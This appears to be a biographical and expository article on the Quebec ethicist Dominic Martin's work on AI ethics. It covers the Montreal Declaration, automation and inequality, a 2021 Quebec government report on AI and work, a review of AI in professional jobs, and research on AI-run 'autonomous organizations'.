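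The philosopher François Kammerer goes further in *Ethics without sentience* and argues that sentience is the wrong basis for moral status. He assumes that the mind consists only of material processes. Some who hold this view think conscious experience is an illusion, in which case nothing is sentient in the strict sense and sentience cannot give anyone moral status. Others think experience is real but physical. Kammerer replies that people's inner sense of their experience would then be partly mistaken, and that there might be no fact about which physical processes count as experience.

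In *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, Dung defends the usual view against this kind of argument. Vague boundaries alone do not seem enough to defeat the view, since many important things have them. Adulthood, for example, matters morally even though nobody can name the exact moment a child becomes an adult. But vagueness would be a bigger problem for AI if most machines turned out to fall in the unclear area. *Defending Sentientism*, a reply to another critic, Joshua Shepherd, suggests that the view it defends is moving closer to the mainstream.

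In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025) again defend the relational view and criticize traditional theories for relying on properties such as rationality, sentience and species membership. As of late 2026, philosophers still disagree about whether an AI system must be sentient to have moral status, and they have no agreed test for sentience in AI.

### Montreal's AI ethics community

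Martin did this work while Montreal was becoming a centre of AI ethics as well as AI research. On 2 and 3 November 2017, the city hosted a forum on the socially responsible development of AI. Martin discussed the duty to account for algorithms there, on a panel that included the computer scientist Joelle Pineau and the law professor Ian Kerr. On 3 November, the Université de Montréal began public consultations on the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI.

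The declaration was an attempt at the collective decision-making that Martin had discussed in his paper. According to *Démarche et méthodologie* (Dilhac and Abrassart, 2018), the organizers started from a draft with seven values, such as autonomy, justice and privacy, and held about fifteen workshops. More than 500 people took part, and the final version has ten principles, including new ones on subjects such as prudence and the environment. In one workshop scenario, participants discussed how self-driving cars should share the street. Most thought that a human should make the final decision whenever fundamental interests are at stake. That rule would be reasonable in a hospital or a court, but it would not work in the tunnel, where nobody has time to decide. Martin organized an evening of discussion on the declaration at UQAM on 15 February 2018 and co-wrote the report on it.

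Éric Martin (2021), another Quebec scholar, attacks AI ethics in *L'éthique de l'intelligence artificielle, ou la misère de la philosophie 2.0* as a varnish that makes the technology socially acceptable. He complains that ethicists debate whom a self-driving car should kill but take capitalism and the development of AI for granted. Dilhac and Abrassart had already responded to the complaint that writing principles for AI amounts to endorsing it, arguing that criticism alone would neither stop innovation nor change its course. This is a practical reason to take part, but it assumes that society cannot refuse the technology, which Éric Martin disputes. His criticism has some force against Dominic Martin's 2017 paper, which is more about who should control autonomous machines than about whether anyone should build them.

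Since 2019 Dominic Martin has organized the Montreal Speaker Series in the Ethics of AI, and by 2022 he was head of AI ethics at the CRÉ, according to the Council of Canadian Academies. In one talk listed by Obvia, Lê Nguyên Hoang described recommendation algorithms as "a fantastic opportunity for good" and noted that they account for 70% of views on YouTube. Another speaker questioned the habit of treating surveillance as a choice between security and privacy.

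## AI in workplaces and in the running of organizations, 2021 to 2026

Martin's work on AI since 2021 is mostly about employment and management. He had already set out his views on jobs in a 2018 *Policy Options* article, *Shedding light on confusion around AI and work*. A Gallup poll had just found that 73% of American adults expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created. Martin also thought the labour market would probably shrink, but he distrusted the figures people used to describe the change.

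Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated that 47% of jobs were at high risk of automation. Martin objects that AI may not only take over existing tasks but also lead firms to reorganize their work and invent new kinds of business, as Google and Facebook had done, and that nobody can count the jobs in businesses that do not exist yet. He also writes that 30% of American jobs are in transport, a figure that is far too high even on a broad definition of the industry.

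Martin doubted that learning to code, which many technology leaders wanted workers to do, was the best preparation, because AI could automate coding too. He recommended fundamental subjects such as mathematics, philosophy, chemistry and the arts, which he thought would help people adapt and would be harder to automate. AI systems now write a great deal of software, which supports his doubt about coding, but they have also become very good at mathematics, so a demanding subject may not be safe from automation. He also argued that people find these subjects hard to learn once they have started work, which is still a good reason to study them earlier.

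### Who gains from automation

Martin expected automation to increase inequality in two ways. Workers who lose their jobs lose their wages, while owners keep earning. The total value of capital, such as machines, software and shares, also grows relative to what people earn from work, and fewer people own capital than earn wages. If a trucking company replaces its drivers with self-driving trucks, some of the money that went to hundreds of drivers will go to the company's few owners.

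Among the remedies he considered, a basic income would compensate people who lose their jobs, but it faces political obstacles and the state would have to pay for it. Bill Gates had proposed a tax on robots for this purpose, but Martin feared it would slow innovation. He preferred Thomas Piketty's tax on capital and thought AI might strengthen the case for it. Such a general tax would also avoid penalizing a firm for buying a robot rather than a building.

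Martin's most distinctive suggestion was to turn large technology companies into cooperatives, at least in part, so that their workers or customers would share the profits from AI directly. He admitted that economists' scepticism about cooperatives might be justified, and asked only that people reconsider the question. How widely the profits were shared would depend largely on who the members were. An AI company owned by its engineers would share its profits among people who are already well paid, and give nothing to a driver who lost his job to its software. A cooperative of customers would spread the money more widely.

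Workers can also influence a firm without owning it. Martin lists a May 2018 talk on "weak worker participation" as a "governance technology". He gave it at a Canadian industrial relations conference, where he also joined a roundtable on AI.

### The 2021 report to the Quebec government

In June 2021 the Commission de l'éthique en science et en technologie, which advises the Quebec government on ethics, published the report *Les effets de l'intelligence artificielle sur le monde du travail*. Martin was one of nine external members of the report's working committee, most of them professors of economics, political science or industrial relations. David Rocheleau-Houle, an ethics adviser, researched and wrote the text, which the Commission adopted as its own. Martin lists the report among his publications, but it is impossible to tell which of its conclusions came from him.

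The committee's task was to recommend policies that would help the spread of AI at work lead to a fairer distribution of wealth. The Commission expected AI to eliminate some jobs and create others, but thought the changes in existing jobs would matter at least as much. The Commission was not certain that AI would increase inequality, but saw good reasons to expect that it would.

Two of its eleven recommendations are that the government should measure how AI affects work and vulnerable people, and that it should study how its own AI investments and tax measures affect inequality as well as productivity. According to Quebec's economy ministry, public and private investment in AI in the province had reached $2.3 billion.

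The Commission also called for more generous income support, opposed any cut in help for the poorest, and recommended measures against insecurity and inequality whatever the outcome of the debate on a basic income. It said that if AI worsened inequality, the government should also increase a tax credit for workers and raise more revenue for redistribution.

That condition could be hard to apply. If a call centre dismisses fifty people after buying a chatbot during a recession, nobody can easily tell how many would have kept their jobs without the chatbot. A government that waits for clear evidence may wait for years. The advice on income support avoids this problem because it does not require proof that AI caused the hardship.

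For workers, the Commission recommended

- automatic access to federal employment insurance for people in irregular work, such as those who find jobs through an app,
- labour standards that protect these people, and collective representation for all workers,
- better access to training and career advice, and
- participation in decisions about new technology, possibly as a legal right.

The last of these is close to Martin's interest in worker participation. On other points the Commission was more cautious than he had been. None of its recommendations mentions cooperatives or a tax on capital. It also reminded the government to keep developing people's digital skills, though Martin had not wanted to make that the priority.

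The Commission based its analysis on narrow AI, systems that each do one fairly specific task. It accepted that a superintelligence could threaten humanity's future, but considered this very unlikely and preferred to study nearer-term effects. It also wrote that existing systems could not take on new tasks without retraining on other data. That description was soon outdated, since the same chatbot can now translate a letter, draft a contract and write a program. The recommendations remain more relevant because most of them concern how to share gains and losses, whatever kind of machine produces them.

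### AI in professional jobs

Research on automation had concentrated on factories and less skilled work. With three colleagues from UQAM and an adviser from the Confédération des syndicats nationaux (CSN), a Quebec union federation, Martin looked instead at professionals such as doctors, lawyers, teachers and social workers. More than 400,000 professionals in Quebec belong to one of the 46 professional orders that license them. Their work depends on judgement that usually only their peers can assess, and AI systems had begun to produce judgements too.

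Trottier, Oiry and colleagues (2024), in *Étendue et enjeux de l'intelligence artificielle dans les emplois professionnels*, carried out a scoping review, a survey of existing writing on a subject. They searched academic databases and the websites of professional bodies, found 867 documents, including duplicates, and kept 158. Of those, 50 were academic and the rest were mainly press articles, web pages and reports.

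Health was the largest sector, with 88 of the 197 sector mentions (a document could cover several sectors). Administration had 40, education 34 and law 11. Health's lead may partly reflect the search, which used more than twenty terms for health and only four for law. The applications include sorting medical files, screening job applicants and predicting whether an offender will reoffend.

The age of the documents limits the findings more seriously. Trottier and colleagues date 87% of them to between 2016 and 2020, and none of those with a known date is later. The review, published in 2024, therefore describes AI at work before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It is a useful record of what people hoped and feared at the time, but it cannot show how a lawyer or teacher works with a chatbot today. A press article about an application is also weak evidence that anyone uses it. Trottier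 and colleagues call for more studies of how work changes once a particular profession adopts AI.

### Whose interests, and whose consent

The review's discussion of business ethics is close to Martin's earlier work. It starts with the question of whom a firm should develop AI for, and compares shareholder primacy with stakeholder theory, both of which he had criticized in his thesis. Under shareholder primacy, a firm may adopt a system that puts its staff under more stress if the savings are large enough. Under stakeholder theory, it may give up some profit to protect their work, but the theory does not settle what to do when stakeholders disagree. For instance, a decision aid in a private clinic might improve diagnoses but make visits more impersonal and the reasons for a treatment harder to explain.

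Trottier and colleagues argue that an employee's formal agreement to work with the technology, which a firm might cite in its defence, is not always a voluntary choice. A nurse, for example, may have no comparable job where she could avoid the system. Even if her employer does not require her to use it, she may become less productive or lose her colleagues' respect if she refuses. Trottier and colleagues compare this to the cloud software of Microsoft and Google, which is optional in many offices but hard to work without.

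This argument needs a limit, because refusing almost any useful tool puts a person at some disadvantage. A surgeon who will not look at X-rays will lose patients, but nobody would say that the hospital has forced X-rays on her. The review draws on the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti, who holds that a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. On that view, the disadvantage of refusing AI matters only when it is so serious that refusal is no longer acceptable. People will disagree about which disadvantages are that serious, but losing one's livelihood clearly is and a little inconvenience is not.

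The CSN proposes that workers negotiate together. Its unions already seek clauses in collective agreements that protect workers from harm caused by new technology and give them a say in how it changes their work. The union's part of the review also describes an accountant who assesses a company for a loan and disagrees with the AI system. It is unclear whether she could still rely on her own judgement, or whether her professional order would protect her if she did. Consent alone would not help her much, since she may have agreed to use the system without knowing who would be blamed for its mistakes.

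The accountant would also need to know why the system reached its conclusion. The review's section on computer science describes two ways to explain this. A bank can choose a simpler model whose steps people can follow, though it may be less accurate. Or it can keep the complex model, train a simpler one to imitate it, and use the imitation as an explanation. The imitation helps only if it is faithful, and it could mislead her where the two models differ.

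### Autonomous organizations

Martin's current project considers what would happen if AI helped to run an organization, rather than serving only as a tool for its employees. The project's French title translates as "Autonomous organizations: future issues in the ownership and governance of firms". His partners are Michel Magnan, with whom he wrote about executive pay, and Joé T. Martineau of HEC Montréal, a French-language business school. Martineau holds a chair in organizational ethics and AI governance, according to *L'éthique organisationnelle à l'ère de l'IA* (Martineau and Rahni, 2026).

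The project belongs to a research programme of IVADO, a consortium for AI research, training and technology transfer. The Université de Montréal leads IVADO with four partners: Polytechnique Montréal, HEC Montréal, Université Laval and McGill. UQAM is not a partner, but Martin is a researcher in the IVADO group on ethics, diversity and Indigenous engagement, which Martineau co-leads.

According to IVADO's *Poste d'auxiliaire de recherche étudiant à temps partiel*, a notice for a student assistant to start in January 2025, the project's researchers want to anticipate how AI could transform the governance and administration of organizations, determine whether such changes would be legitimate, and recommend good ways to use AI before the changes happen. The notice does not define an autonomous organization, but these aims imply one that hands some of its governance or administration to AI.

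According to *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (2025), the legal scholar Martin Petrin introduced the idea of a "leaderless entity" in 2019. Petrin expects AI to replace managers as well as directors, which would make it pointless to separate the board from the management it supervises. Florian Möslein, also a legal scholar, looks instead to decentralized autonomous organizations, which follow rules written in computer code and record their transactions on a blockchain, a shared ledger like the one bitcoin uses. Members of such an organization can read its rules in advance, though they may later regret them, whereas an AI manager could adapt to unforeseen events but its owners might not be able to predict its decisions.

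An efficient decision may still lack legitimacy. Suppose a company must close one of its two plants, and an AI system is better than the board at predicting which closure will cost less. The workers may still object that nobody they can question made the decision. Martin does not seem to oppose such systems in principle, since he wrote in his thesis that society ought to use a computer if it could allocate goods better than the market. But someone still has to choose the system's goals, and a system designed to serve the shareholders might close a different plant from one that also factors in the harm to the towns. Martin discussed this problem in his 2017 paper on who should decide for machines.

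The project's title also mentions ownership. AI could affect ownership by changing the costs of governing a firm, which are central to Henry Hansmann's explanation of investor ownership. If AI made it easier for two thousand members of a cooperative to compare proposals and find a compromise, cooperatives would be at less of a disadvantage. But investors could also use AI to supervise managers more cheaply, which could increase that disadvantage. Which effect would be larger is an open question.

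Giving advice so early is hard, and Martin had warned in 2018 that predictions about AI and work were speculative. Waiting is also risky, because a firm that has dismissed its managers and rebuilt its procedures around an AI system may find it expensive to go back. In July 2026, IVADO listed the project as ongoing and named no results.

IVADO lists a second project, on how people's ethical competence develops in the face of AI. Martin is working on it with Martineau and Allison Marchildon of the Université de Sherbrooke. It continues his interest in moral competence, the subject of the review he co-wrote in 2023. It could also matter for autonomous organizations, because a manager who is supposed to overrule an AI system's unethical choices must be able to recognize them.

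### Advisory work and current roles

According to the Council of Canadian Academies, Martin was also a member of the expert panel for *Quantum Potential*, its 2023 report on quantum technologies. Such panels write their reports collectively, so his own contribution is unclear. An undated page from MUTEK Barcelona, the Spanish edition of a Montreal festival of electronic music and digital art, lists him as a speaker.

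Martin was head of AI ethics at the CRÉ in 2022. By May 2026, according to Obvia, he was co-director of the Ethics and Economics axis, one of the CRÉ's research divisions. He gave the same title on his website in September 2026, but did not say when he took the position or whether he still led the work on AI ethics.

In September 2026, the website also listed him as a researcher member of IVADO, a regular research member of Obvia, and a member of the Groupe de recherche interuniversitaire en philosophie politique (GRIPP), which brings together political philosophers from several universities. Obvia has more than 240 members from Quebec and abroad, according to its *Community* page. Martin belongs to its groups on work and employment, on ethics and governance, and on law and cybersecurity. Obvia and the CRÉ also hold lunchtime talks together. At one of them, the data scientist Véronique Tremblay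 discussed what it means for an algorithm to be fair.

Martin may no longer belong to HumanIA, a research group at UQAM, or hold his post at the Chaire de coopération Guy-Bernier. The Council of Canadian Academies listed both affiliations in 2022, but his website mentioned neither in September 2026. They may just be missing from the site, since its list of his publications is also incomplete.
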